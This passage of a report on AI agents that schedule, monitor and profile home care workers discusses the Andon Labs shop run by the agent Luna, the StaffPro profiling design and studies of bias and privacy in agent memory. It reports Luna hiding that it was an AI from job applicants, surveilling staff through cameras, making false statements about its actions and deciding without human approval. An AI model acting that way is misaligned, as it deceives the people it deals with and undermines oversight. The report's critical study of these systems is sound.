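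A person could approve the match before the agent contacts anyone, after a worker accepts, or only when the agent gets stuck. AlayaCare says agencies set approval rules, escalation points and confidence thresholds in advance, and the agent hands over anything outside those limits. It also promises that every AI action is "logged and human-approved". That is hard to reconcile with schedules that update without manual follow-up, unless approving the rules counts as approving every action taken under them. AlayaCare expects the agents to gain autonomy as they prove reliable.

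If a coordinator has to approve every booking, a client who needs to get out of bed at 6:10 may have to wait because no coordinator is at her desk. A sensible rule would let the agent book on its own when the client already knows the worker, but have a coordinator decide whether to send a stranger to a client with dementia. No worker should lose shifts for refusing a call unless a person has looked at the reason.

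AlayaCare applies the same approach to visit records. When an EVV check fails, an agent can review the location and times, ask for clarification and apply a correction, or send the case to a person. An agent that asks the worker about a failed check-in ten minutes later will probably get a better answer than an office that asks at the end of the month. But auditors in Colorado already regarded visits that staff typed in afterwards as weak evidence of care. A correction that software applies to a record made by other software could be even weaker evidence, unless the log keeps the original entry and the worker's reply.

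### The companies' figures

AlayaCare says its technology can automatically resolve more than 80% of visit verification errors. That figure doesn't measure how many corrections were right, and an agent can resolve an error by closing it. The company also reports that one customer, Bien Chez Soi, cut its vacant visits by 42% with Visit Optimizer, a different product from the agent that contacts workers.

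Independent evidence is scarce. The National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care*, published in April 2026 with funding from the US government, examined AI tools across 40 responsibilities of home care workers and agencies. It found "very few examples of rigorous, independent evaluations" that would confirm the benefits companies describe. It cites peer-reviewed studies of some products for clients, including a pill dispenser and a wearable that tracks daily activity, but for tools that manage workers it relies mostly on the companies' own claims. Honor, a large American home care network, says its AI scheduling has improved worker retention and client satisfaction, but nobody has independently verified this.

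The council also warns that a rigid scheduling algorithm might not account for a worker's caring duties at home or a client's wish to see a worker they know. It suggests that agencies ask workers and clients about these systems. Accounts from care workers who take calls from the agents would be especially useful, because the published praise comes from executives and managers. A worker might be glad to hear from a polite program instead of a desperate coordinator whom she finds hard to refuse, or she might resent having to explain to a machine that her child is sick.

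Cera could produce much better evidence fairly cheaply by introducing its agents at some branches months before others. It could then compare the two groups on unfilled visits, resignations and the number of different workers each client saw, as well as on time saved in the office.

### Predicting who will leave

Retention agents depend on forecasts of resignations, which are easy to oversell. The National Council on Aging says these tools analyse absences, performance trends, staff surveys and scheduling patterns. It gives the example of IBM Watson Talent, and notes that the claimed 95% accuracy in predicting turnover is IBM's own figure.

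Even if the 95% accuracy figure is true, it may mean little. About 2% of workers in English adult social care leave each month at the current turnover rate, so a program that always predicted nobody would leave that month would be correct for about 98% of workers.

A more useful program would try to identify workers who are about to resign. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers, of whom 20 will resign next month, and its program correctly flags 95% of those 20 and correctly clears 95% of the rest. It flags 19 of the workers who will resign but also 49 of the 980 who will stay, so 49 of the 68 workers who get a call had no plans to leave.

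The effect of wrongly flagging a worker as likely to leave depends on what the company does next. A friendly call and an offer of a shorter drive will not harm a worker who was already happy, and she may appreciate them. The danger is that the flag affects other decisions. If the software predicts that a worker will leave, a supervisor with one place on a training course may give it to somebody else. That gives the worker a reason to leave, which can make the prediction come true.

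The National Council on Aging also warns that errors or bias could label the wrong worker a "flight risk" while others who need attention go unnoticed. For example, a worker who misses shifts because of a chronic illness but intends to stay for years may have an attendance record much like that of someone interviewing elsewhere.

The call also puts the worker in an awkward position. She may be thinking of leaving because of her supervisor, but she cannot know who will read her answer if she says so. Cera could reduce this problem by telling workers at the start of the call why the agent is ringing, what it will record and who will see the record.

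### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, went much further than any care company has announced. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company leased a shop for three years and put an agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000 to spend, a company card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games.

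Luna's underlying model has changed over time. The Next Web identifies it as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna was running on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in August. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December a screen in the shop displayed the name Claude Fable 5.2. The current Luna might therefore not repeat an error from April.

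Andon Labs formally employs the staff whom the AI agent Luna manages, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, according to Fortune (2026). The company believes nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgement alone. These protections make the experiment more ethical, but also a gentler test than an ordinary employer would provide, because an hourly care worker whose shifts depend on an agent has no such guarantee.

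Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It did not always reveal that it was an AI unless a candidate asked. Luna said that mentioning it in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Those deterred would presumably have included people with the strongest views about working for a machine, who had the most reason to want to know.

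The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. A shop can open late with little harm, but the same mistake in home care would leave a whole morning's clients in bed, and the coordinator would have no rota to check who was missing.

Much of this happened without anyone checking first. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under the agent's name, Luna listed employee schedule changes among the week's decisions and added, "No human approved those decisions first." A model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with how Andon Labs set up the shop. NBC News (2026) visited in April and found that the team tried to stay out of the way but that the shop still needed significant human help.

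Luna also had access to the shop's security cameras. After seeing stills that showed staff on their phones, it wrote a rule about phone use. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the harms as including surveillance of employees and false statements by Luna about what it had done. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is better used to find the press reports than as evidence.

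Shops commonly have cameras, and managers commonly dislike seeing staff on their phones. The difference here was that the AI manager could check the cameras at any time and write a policy straight afterwards. The same rule would be a bad one in care, because a home care worker looking at her phone may be checking in for EVV, reading the care plan or recording that a client has taken his tablets. An AI manager could not tell any of these from scrolling by looking at a still image.

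Andon Labs runs a second workplace, a café in Stockholm, with an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put Mona's oddest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and named it the "Hall of Shame". The staff could correct Mona because they were in the kitchen and felt free to laugh at it. A care worker can also correct an agent that sends her alone to a client who needs two people, provided she can reach someone and arguing does not count against her.

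### The dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna, an AI boss, had decided to dismiss an employee for lateness. As far as the company knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. TIME published the story the same day in Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026).

The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under Luna's own handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. Because the employee was on time for only six shifts, the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If the first three were unexcused and fell within 30 days, a warning was due by then.

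Luna did not apply the policy because, according to Andon Labs, the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, adds that Luna formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. On one of those 17 days, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, draws on the company's post to describe problems besides lateness. The employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" when they were about to leave the shop unattended.

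Eventually the people at Andon Labs stepped in and asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. It changed its recommendation to dismissal after further prompting, and after a member of staff told it that the employee had already received warnings. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and went ahead with it. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna did not deliver the news because it thought a conversation with a person would be better.

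Published accounts differ on those earlier warnings. The Next Web reports months of progressive warnings and extra training, and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* gives a similar version. The Star reports that Luna routinely forgave the lateness. Both accounts could be partly true if Luna sent the employee many messages about punctuality but never issued the formal written warning that its handbook required.

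The disagreement matters because the handbook made a warning the step before dismissal. If the employee had never had a formal warning, Luna's first recommendation applied its own rules correctly, and the people who prompted it led it to change a correct answer. If there had been a formal warning, dismissal was a reasonable next step. Only the message log could settle whether there was one, and an employee who wanted to dispute the decision would need to see it.

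Some retellings deserve little weight. LobsterBlog, a newsletter, says Luna answered "no worries" to 27 late arrivals, which matches the other accounts only if colleagues were late too. It also claims that the manager had made clear that they wanted the dismissal. The title of the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) describes the dismissal as "leading to financial losses", but the shop had been losing money long before then. According to LobsterBlog, its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months.

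Luna had the record but failed to act on it for weeks, then reached a harsher conclusion as people asked it more pointed questions. The influence ran mostly from people to the software, the reverse of the usual worry that a manager will approve whatever the software recommends. A care coordinator who wanted to be rid of a worker could influence an agent in the same way, on purpose or without noticing, by asking whether the worker was really a good fit until it agreed. She could then tell the worker that the system had recommended dismissal.

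Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other AI models and concluded that the most advanced would have made the same recommendation as Luna, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. The replays help show whether the recommendation was a fluke, but they are less informative about management, because Luna's main failure was doing nothing in the preceding weeks. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner. He worries more about later models, which he says companies are training "to be more ruthless and follow goals".

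After the unreliable worker was dismissed, Luna hurried to fill the vacancy. Barmann reports that it recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview. Luna also negotiated wages, and according to an April headline on SFist, the local news site where Barmann writes, it paid its female employees less. Luna had about three employees, so a difference in pay could have many causes. A care company whose agent negotiates wages with hundreds of workers, most of them women, would have enough data to check whether the agent pays women less.

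One of the remaining workers told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him, because he thought the colleague was unreliable and strange to work with. He was more bothered that Luna was failing to make the shop any money. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TIME's report, reports that another worker said the arrangement made him feel sick and that he was there because he needed a job. These views are compatible, because a worker can find a manager that hardly notices lateness easy to work for and still dislike depending on it.

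In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, found a different weakness when they tried to buy something in the shop while Luna was offline. The employee there could not take their money because nobody had authorised staff to accept payment without Luna. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs they had ordered arrived broken, according to The Next Web. Care companies should plan for the same failure. If only the agent can change the roster and it stops working at six in the morning, a worker willing to cover a visit may have no way to find out the address.

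### Experiments on AI and human managers

One shop with a handful of staff and no human manager for comparison cannot show whether agents manage better or worse than people, but experiments can, at least for simple work. An online field experiment found no significant difference between AI and human managers in workers' performance or in how fairly workers felt they were treated, although people disapproved of the idea of an AI manager.

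The gap between opinion and experience may arise because people object to an AI boss in principle but find, once the work starts, that the manager makes little difference to them. Managers may also matter less in online tasks than in most jobs. "No significant difference" means only that the data did not show a difference, which is a weaker claim than "equally good". A care worker relies on her manager for her hours, her travel time and help when a client falls, so she has more to lose from a bad manager than someone doing a task online.

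Broader research on AI at work has the same limitation. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that more than 70% of experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. They judged complexity by the knowledge and context a task requires, how clear its goal is, and how much it depends on other people's work. Finding cover at six in the morning for a frightened client with dementia would count as complex on most of these criteria.

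Two of the experiments they review are more directly relevant to managers. In one, at a telemarketing company, an AI chatbot found promising customers and passed them to 40 human sales agents. The better agents became more creative and sold more, while the weaker ones slowed down, because the customers from the chatbot were harder to serve. A care coordinator could face a similar change. If an AI agent fills all the easy visits, she will spend her day on the ones it could not fill, such as visits to the client who has sent three workers away. Spending half as much time on the phone would not make her job half as hard, and a new coordinator would have no easy cases to learn on.

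The other experiment gave 640 small business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser over WhatsApp. On average it made no difference to their results. Owners who were already doing well increased their revenue by about 15%, but those who were doing badly lost 8%. The adviser gave both groups similar suggestions, but the weaker owners tended to follow generic ones, such as cutting prices, while the stronger owners picked out advice that suited their business. This is a reason to doubt that an agent can make up for a manager's inexperience. A new care coordinator may accept all of its suggestions because she doesn't yet know her clients well enough to tell which to ignore.

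Disapproval can also be useful if people have some power to act on it. Researchers studied the public debates over ClueBot, a program that judges people's edits to Wikipedia and sometimes overrules them (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026). It was catching about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism. Contributors objected to some of its judgments during the approval process, and the developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge it. Wikipedia's volunteers could argue in public and leave if they lost, whereas most care workers first encounter an agent when it phones them, after the company has bought it.

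## What an agent remembers about staff

An agent can store what a care worker says in a two-minute call about a Sunday shift and use it to plan her shifts for years. Care companies have published little about what their agents store. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which programs stand in for people. The closest test on real work used transcripts from call centres rather than care.

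### From a phone call to a note

Persistent memory is usually kept in a database outside the language model. The agent writes a note, stores it, retrieves it when it looks relevant, and later updates or deletes it. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent efficiency, groups these steps into construction, management and access.

Suppose a home care worker turns down a shift, saying, "I can't do Hillside before nine this month. Mum's in hospital and I'm there till late." A language model then summarises the call. It might write "No Hillside visits before 9 a.m. until 31 May", which is all the information needed for scheduling. Or it might write "Reluctant to work mornings, family problems", which makes a temporary problem look like a character trait and gives no end date.

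Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off at this step. Long notes cost more to process each time the agent uses them, but notes that are too short may lack what it needs to decide correctly. A company that wants to keep its bills down will prefer short notes, which can easily leave out the reason for a refusal.

An agent can store a memory as text or as changes to the model's internal state or parameters. Yang and colleagues note that text is easier to inspect, edit and cite. Records about staff should therefore be stored as text, so that a supervisor can read them to the worker they describe.

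When the agent plans next month's roster, it cannot give the model every note it has written, so it commonly picks the notes closest in meaning to the current question. A search for "early visits in Hillside" might find the note about mornings and miss a later one recording that the worker's mother is home. The agent could then plan the roster without using a note it had saved, much as Luna lost track of its own attendance policy.

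Some systems only add notes, so "avoid mornings" remains in memory alongside "mornings fine again". Others let a language model merge or overwrite old notes, which keeps the memory tidy but can erase the worker's own words. Others let memories fade with age. Deleting a note doesn't change any summary or score the agent has already based on it unless the software recalculates them.

All this matters more when the entries are free-text judgements about people. Someone can check the start time in a visit log against the client's account or the phone's location, and a worker who knows the formula can recalculate her reliability score, crude as it is. There is no similar way to check a note that calls her "reluctant". It is also unclear whether the worker used the word herself, a supervisor used it, or the model guessed, and an agent that retrieves the note six months later will probably treat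 all three alike.

### StaffPro's picture of a worker

*StaffPro* (Maritan, 2025) describes an agent that assigns work and profiles the people who do it. The agent is designed for any workplace that divides work into tasks, from consulting firms to hospitals.

StaffPro's template for a worker has nine entries. The employer already knows five of them: job title, salary, calendar, past tasks and their outcomes, and how much work the person can take on in a day. StaffPro estimates the other four, which are technical skills, interpersonal skills, preferences about tasks and preferences about colleagues. In Maritan's tests, StaffPro graded skills on seven levels from "No competence" to "Expert", and preferences on five levels from "Strong aversion" to "Strong preference".

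The estimates start as ordinary text, such as a performance review, a colleague's comment or a worker's reason for refusing a task. StaffPro inserts the text into a prompt, and the language model returns a short structured record, which Maritan calls an observation. An observation about a skill lists the worker, the person who gave the opinion, the skill and the worker's level in it.

Suppose a supervisor writes of a care worker, "Very safe on the hoist, but Mr Jones's daughter waited two days for a call back." The model might extract a high skill level for using a hoist and a low one for communicating with families. If the office forgot to pass on the daughter's message, the low level is unfair, but the number alone wouldn't show that.

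StaffPro stores each observation with the time, the type of source, a pointer to the original text, and a copy of the prompt and the model's answer. A manager can trace the low level back to the sentence about the daughter and correct it. This is the design's best feature for workers, provided that somebody checks these records. Whether a worker can insist on a correction is a legal question as well as a technical one.

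Unlike with skills, StaffPro accepts evidence about preferences only from the worker. Maritan assumes that workers don't lie about what they like. That assumption is shaky in home care, where a worker without guaranteed hours has a good reason to tell the agent that she likes working weekends even if she doesn't.

StaffPro builds schedules with a conventional scheduling program, which handles hard constraints, and a language model, which rates how well each person suits each task. Workers can object to the proposed schedule, and supervisors review the objections. StaffPro adds the workers' reasons to their profiles. So when a care worker explains why she turned down a client, her explanation becomes data about her, even if she doesn't realize it.

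Maritan also suggests that StaffPro could adapt its writing and speaking style to a worker's psychological profile, which might make conversations more pleasant. But an agent that calls to fill a Sunday visit could use the same profile to learn that one worker gives in whenever the agent mentions that the client lives alone.

### How long an old complaint counts

Each observation is only one person's opinion on one day, so StaffPro averages them. It gives each rating a weight:

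weight = authority of the observer × γ^(age of the rating)

Supervisors set each observer's authority as a number, and Maritan advises giving higher numbers to observers who are authoritative and impartial. The discount factor γ (gamma) is above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a rating loses a tenth of its remaining weight each period, and about half its weight in six and a half periods. StaffPro's estimate is the weighted average of the ratings. For preferences, the weights depend only on the ratings' age, since the worker is the only observer.

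Suppose the care worker has three ratings for communicating with families, on a scale from 0 to 6. The supervisor gave her a 2 ten periods ago, and colleagues who have made double visits with her gave the other two.

| Rating | Observer | Authority | Age in periods | Weight with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Supervisor | 2 | 10 | 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 |
| 5 | Colleague | 1 | 5 | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 |
| 5 | Colleague | 1 | 2 | 0.9² = 0.81 |

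The estimate is (0.70 × 2 + 0.59 × 5 + 0.81 × 5) ÷ (0.70 + 0.59 + 0.81), which is about 4.0. Without the old complaint it would be 5. If the company reserves its better-paid visits for people rated at least 4.5, she still can't get them because of a two-day delay that may have been the office's fault.

Discounting helps her, since her estimate would be 3.5 without it. But if nobody rates her again, all three weights shrink in the same proportion and the estimate stays at 4.0. An old complaint loses influence only when newer ratings arrive, so when a worker returns from a year's maternity leave, the complaint affects her estimate as much as it did when she left. If a period is a month, the old ratings have lost most of their weight by then, and one new 5 from a colleague would raise the estimate to about 4.6, which is enough for the better-paid visits. However, she has to be given suitable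 visits before anyone can rate her on them.

The company also has to decide how long a period is. If a period is a month, the complaint loses half its weight in a little over six months. If it is a day, that takes about a week. Fast forgetting helps workers with old complaints, but it makes the estimate less stable, because a few recent opinions decide it. A fixed expiry date would be easier to explain. Under a rule that drops complaints after nine periods, she would already be at 5.

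Some complaints should not fade like this. If the supervisor gave the 2 because the worker moved a client without the hoist, two colleagues' compliments should not offset it, and a manager should deal with it at once. The formula treats a missed phone call and a dangerous lift the same when both are rated 2.

### Twenty simulated consultants

Maritan tested StaffPro in a simulated consulting firm with 20 consultants and 3,000 tasks, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model. Each consultant had about 60 hidden attributes, such as skill in a technical field or dislike of a particular colleague, and StaffPro started with no information about them. A language model wrote the reviews and comments that real people would have written.

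The simulation distorted opinions about skills with random noise, which changed from one rating to the next, and with a fixed bias, which made a given colleague always overrate or underrate a given person at a given skill. Both were typically about one and a half levels on the seven-level scale.

Averaging reduces random noise but not bias. If a colleague's ratings vary at random by about 1.5 levels, the average of 25 of them is typically off by only 0.3. If the colleague always rates someone 1.5 levels too low, the average is also 1.5 levels too low. StaffPro's estimates likewise improved as feedback accumulated, then settled at a lasting error. From the 1,000th time step onwards, Maritan removed the biases but kept the noise, and the errors fell sharply.

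StaffPro's assignments also moved closer to the best ones available over the first 500 time steps, which supports the idea that knowing staff better leads to better schedules. But the test conditions were favourable. The artificial feedback followed the same assumptions about noise and bias as StaffPro's own method, no simulated worker disputed an assignment, and the simulated supervisors accepted the first workable schedule.

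Home care would be harder in at least two ways. Maritan drew each colleague's bias separately, so some overrated a person while others underrated them, and with enough colleagues the errors partly cancel out. A shared prejudice, such as a dislike of foreign accents, would push most ratings the same way. Home care workers also mostly work alone, so one supervisor and a few clients may be the only people who can rate them. A newer model than Gemini 2.0 Flash would not solve either problem because, as Maritan acknowledges, the quality of the raw feedback limits the quality of the profile.

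StaffPro also never learned some of the consultants' preferences, even after thousands of tasks, because it had never offered them the relevant kind of work. An agent could likewise overlook a care worker who would be excellent with dementia clients if it never sent her to any. A sensible company would offer every willing worker a few visits outside her usual round, even when the software rates someone else slightly higher.

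Maritan proposes estimating workers' stress as a next step, so that the agent can adjust how much work each person gets. The aim is kind, but for a worker on a zero-hours contract less work means less pay, and she may be stressed because she is short of money. The company would do better to measure the causes of stress that it controls, such as long gaps, too little travel time and last-minute changes. It already has the data on these and can fix them without guessing how anyone feels.

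### Old notes and new judgements

In StaffPro, the language model extracts levels and a formula combines them. A simpler agent might give the model the worker's file and the latest evidence and ask for a verdict. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested how the file affects the verdict. They had 18 language models judge 3,000 real call-centre transcripts by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee greeted the customer. Then they changed something that should make no difference, such as the employee's name, and asked again.

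On average, between 5.4% and 13.0% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Information about past performance, such as earlier scores or a coaching note that the employee "needs more empathy", had the largest effect, reversing up to 16.4% of verdicts on the same call. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. Some flips probably had nothing to do with the added information, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

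A manager deciding whether to give a formal warning should know whether the incident is the worker's first or fifth. But that history should not affect the judgment of what happened on a particular call or visit. If it does, a worker with a bad reputation is judged more harshly for each new event, and that judgment then goes into the file. Care companies could avoid much of this by having the software assess each visit without access to the worker's profile, and bringing in the history only when a person decides how to respond.

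Prejudice in the notes can also affect how the agent judges other people. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, using six language models and three memory systems. Over 100 turns of conversation, a simulated user asked ordinary exam-style questions, some of which a program had rewritten to include a prejudiced aside. Every 20 turns, the researchers tested the model on 3,776 scenarios by having it score people for things like salary, efficiency or trustworthiness. The people in each set of scenarios had identical qualifications and differed only in a characteristic such as race, age, religion or disability.

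An equivalent in care would be a coordinator who messages the agent, "Find someone for Saturday, not one of the mums, they always cancel." The request to find someone for Saturday is legitimate and the agent can carry it out, but it also stores the remark about mothers in its memory.

The gaps between groups grew as the conversations went on. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model and a memory system called Mem0, the typical distance between a group's average score and the overall average rose by 5.65 points on a 100-point scale over 80 turns. Prejudice also spread between subjects. When the researchers added only one kind, such as contempt for poor people, bias in other areas increased in about 70% of the pairings they tested, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. Adding prejudice about age often reduced the other biases.

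Ma and colleagues deliberately added bias to as many as 30% of messages, and few coordinators express such strong prejudice so often. Two of the six models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, barely changed. The results show that memory can amplify prejudice in some systems, but not how quickly this would happen in a care company's office.

To reduce the bias, they had a separate model, with no memory of its own, check the notes and attach a warning tag to any that looked biased. With a capable checking model, tagging cut the growth in bias by more than half in most of the combinations they tested. With DeepSeek and Mem0, growth fell from 5.65 points to 2.55. A small, cheap model was a poor checker, and in three of the six combinations bias grew slightly more with its tags than with none. A standing instruction to stay neutral was less effective than tagging by the capable model.

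The paper is inconsistent about when the tagging happens. Its introduction describes tagging a note before the agent stores it, but its method section describes checking the note when the agent retrieves it. Tagging before storage is better for a care company, because a supervisor can see the tag and delete the remark about mothers before anyone relies on it.

Without prejudiced notes, today's models may discriminate much less. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models invented job applications, loan applications and medical cases, changing only the person's name to suggest a different race or gender. Across 7,909 decisions, the differences were very small. Only four of the 34 combinations tested showed a consistent pattern, all in hiring. In those four, the highest and lowest groups were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale, and names suggesting white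 men scored lowest, the opposite of what such tests usually look for. Asking the model to reason at length or simulate a panel did not consistently widen the gaps. But each decision was a single response, without memory or working tools, so the test is weak evidence about an agent that has dealt with the same staff for a year.

An earlier draft of the same paper mistakenly reported substantial discrimination. It compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs on identical input. The gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two, so the method would find a disparity where there was none. A care company checking whether its agent treats six nationalities equally could easily make the same error, and so could a union checking the company.

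### How an agent interprets feelings

Care companies also want agents, such as Cera's retention agent, to notice when workers are unhappy. What an agent has stored about a worker may make it worse at interpreting how they feel.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 language models a standard test of emotional understanding. Each question describes a situation and asks what the person in it most likely feels. The researchers removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on someone's background. They then gave the models a stored profile of the user, either someone with money and connections or someone facing hardship, and repeated the test.

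Scores changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, and nearly always fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 91% of the questions correctly with no profile, 80% with a privileged one and 77% with a disadvantaged one. Most of the drop came from having any profile at all. The gap between privileged and disadvantaged profiles was smaller and did not appear in every model, though it reached five points in DeepSeek-R1. In a related test of advice, some models' performance also varied with the user's age and gender.

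The models in this study are older than the one Luna was using by December 2026, and newer models may cope better. The test also used multiple-choice questions and invented profiles. But an agent could make the same mistake in a call to a care worker. If she says she is tired after a double shift, and the agent has a note that she is a single mother with debts, it might record "struggling at home" instead.

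Fang and colleagues reduced the gap between privileged and disadvantaged users in two small models by training them further on examples where the right answer did not depend on the user's profile. Both models then became somewhat worse at following instructions. A simpler precaution is not to give the agent a worker's personal history before it asks how she is.

### Secrets told to a friendly voice

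Workers who call in sick tend to explain why. A worker who would give her manager one sentence may say much more to an AI agent that sounds patient, particularly if it asks how she is and recalls their last conversation.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, examined how an agent's memory affects what people reveal to it. They built 300 simulated people from anonymised US census records, each with 24 attributes such as age, income, citizenship and disability. A language model played each person through 80 conversations with a support agent. The agent could consult its notes from earlier conversations in only one of the study's two versions, though the software kept the same kind of notes in both. The researchers then had a model infer the attributes from each set of notes.

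In later sessions, the agent's notes contained more information about people if it had consulted them in earlier sessions, and the gap generally grew. People revealed about the same amount in their opening messages with or without memory. After the agent replied, they revealed the exact value of an attribute 18.5% of the time with memory, compared with 12.1% without. With memory, 38% of the agent's replies used something from an earlier conversation, often as an assumption. People then confirmed the assumption or didn't correct it, and the agent recorded it with more certainty.

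A care worker might mention a sore back in March and a hospital appointment in April. In May the agent guesses that she is pregnant and asks, "Shall I keep you off heavy lifts until the baby comes?" If she says yes, she has told her employer that she is pregnant. If she isn't pregnant but is too embarrassed to say so, the agent's wrong guess may stay in her file.

Refusing to answer can also reveal private information. When Kaneko and colleagues told simulated people not to state their attributes, those who were not citizens, had a disability or lacked health insurance declined to discuss the subject more often than others did. After a refusal, the software leaned towards inferring that the person was in the group that refused more often. It became more accurate about non-citizens and less accurate about citizens, and the two changes differed by 30 percentage points. For disability the difference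 was 21 points. A migrant care worker who says "I'd rather not talk about my visa" could therefore help the agent infer the immigration status she wanted to keep private, and a British colleague who says the same could be wrongly recorded as a non-citizen.

These are simulated conversations with a general-purpose assistant, and workers may well be more guarded with an employer's agent. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight real people, whom they asked not to state their attributes. The software inferred more new attributes about each of them with memory on than with it off, but eight people are too few to show how large the effect is.

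The researchers also tried instructing the agent not to state people's attributes, assume them or ask for confirmation of them unless the person had raised them first. In the two models tested, this reduced what the notes revealed to about the level without memory, and the agent stayed just as helpful. Censoring what people said or what the agent stored reduced quality more. Any care company can add this instruction today, but it limits only what the agent draws out of people, not what it does with information they volunteer.

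A company needs a rule about the purposes for which an agent may use what it remembers about staff. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which studies what agents disclose when they use outside tools, relies on the idea of contextual privacy. Whether it is right to pass information on depends on how sensitive it is, who receives it, for what purpose and on what conditions. Having access to a fact for one task does not justify using it in another.

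Sickness is the simplest case. To cover a shift, the agent needs to know which visits are affected, roughly when the worker will be back, and whether she might infect clients, but not her diagnosis. It can text a colleague, "Can you take an eight o'clock in Mill Road?" without explaining that the sick worker is at a clinic.

Information about pregnancy also has a legitimate use, because a pregnant worker may need to avoid lifting and some infections. The agent can store the restriction and its end date without the reason. It should not use the information to decide who gets a place on a training course or to predict who will leave. An entry such as "no lifting until October" may still be enough for a person or a program to guess the reason, so the company should also limit which of its programs can read it.

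An agent can record union activity by accident. If a worker says she can't work Thursday evening because of a union branch meeting, the agent may save the reason as well as the hours. "Unavailable Thursdays, 6 to 9 p.m." would be enough for the roster. If the record also mentions the meeting, a manager can find out who goes to union meetings without asking.

Complaints need the opposite treatment, because too little information may reach the right person. Suppose a worker tells the agent that she won't go back to a client because his son keeps touching her. A system like StaffPro, which turns reasons for refusing work into preferences, could record this report of sexual harassment as a strong aversion to the client and stop sending her there. She would be safe and the roster would be full, but the next worker would go to the same house without a warning. The agent should pass anything that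 sounds like abuse, injury or unsafe work straight to a named person and tell the worker who that is.

### What is worth remembering

Workers can gain a lot from an agent that remembers their circumstances. One care worker is allergic to cats, another can't drive after dark, and a third has to collect a child at 3:15 on school days. A coordinator with 80 workers will forget some of this, and the company loses the rest when she leaves. Workers then have to explain their needs again to her successor, and those who hate asking for favours lose their arrangements.

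An agent's memory also makes workers less dependent on one person's goodwill. Human coordinators remember who let them down on Christmas Day, and nobody can inspect that memory or limit how long it lasts. An agent's notes are at least in writing. If the company lets workers read them, a woman who has asked three times for fewer evening visits can prove it, and can see that colleagues got fewer after asking once.

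The simulations also showed gains. StaffPro asked people fewer questions as it learned about them. In Kaneko and colleagues' study, memory made the agent's responses more helpful and much more consistent with earlier conversations, which matters to workers tired of repeating themselves.

Most of these benefits come from what workers choose to tell the agent about when, where and with whom they can work, while much of the danger comes from what the agent concludes about their character, health or loyalty. So a care company could keep most of the benefits by storing workers' own requests and leaving judgements about workers to supervisors, who would sign them. At the end of the call about Hillside, the agent would read back its note, "No visits there before nine until 31 May." The worker could correct it on the spot, and the software would delete it on 1 June.

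## How a worker can challenge an automated decision

If nobody reads an agent's note back to the worker, she learns of a mistake only from its effects, such as no longer getting calls about work. To put it right, she has to find out that software made the decision, get the reasons and data behind it, have the errors corrected, reach a person with the power to change the outcome, and obtain a remedy for what she lost. If she fails at any of these steps, either the decision stands or she is left with the loss.

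### Ruth's missing visits

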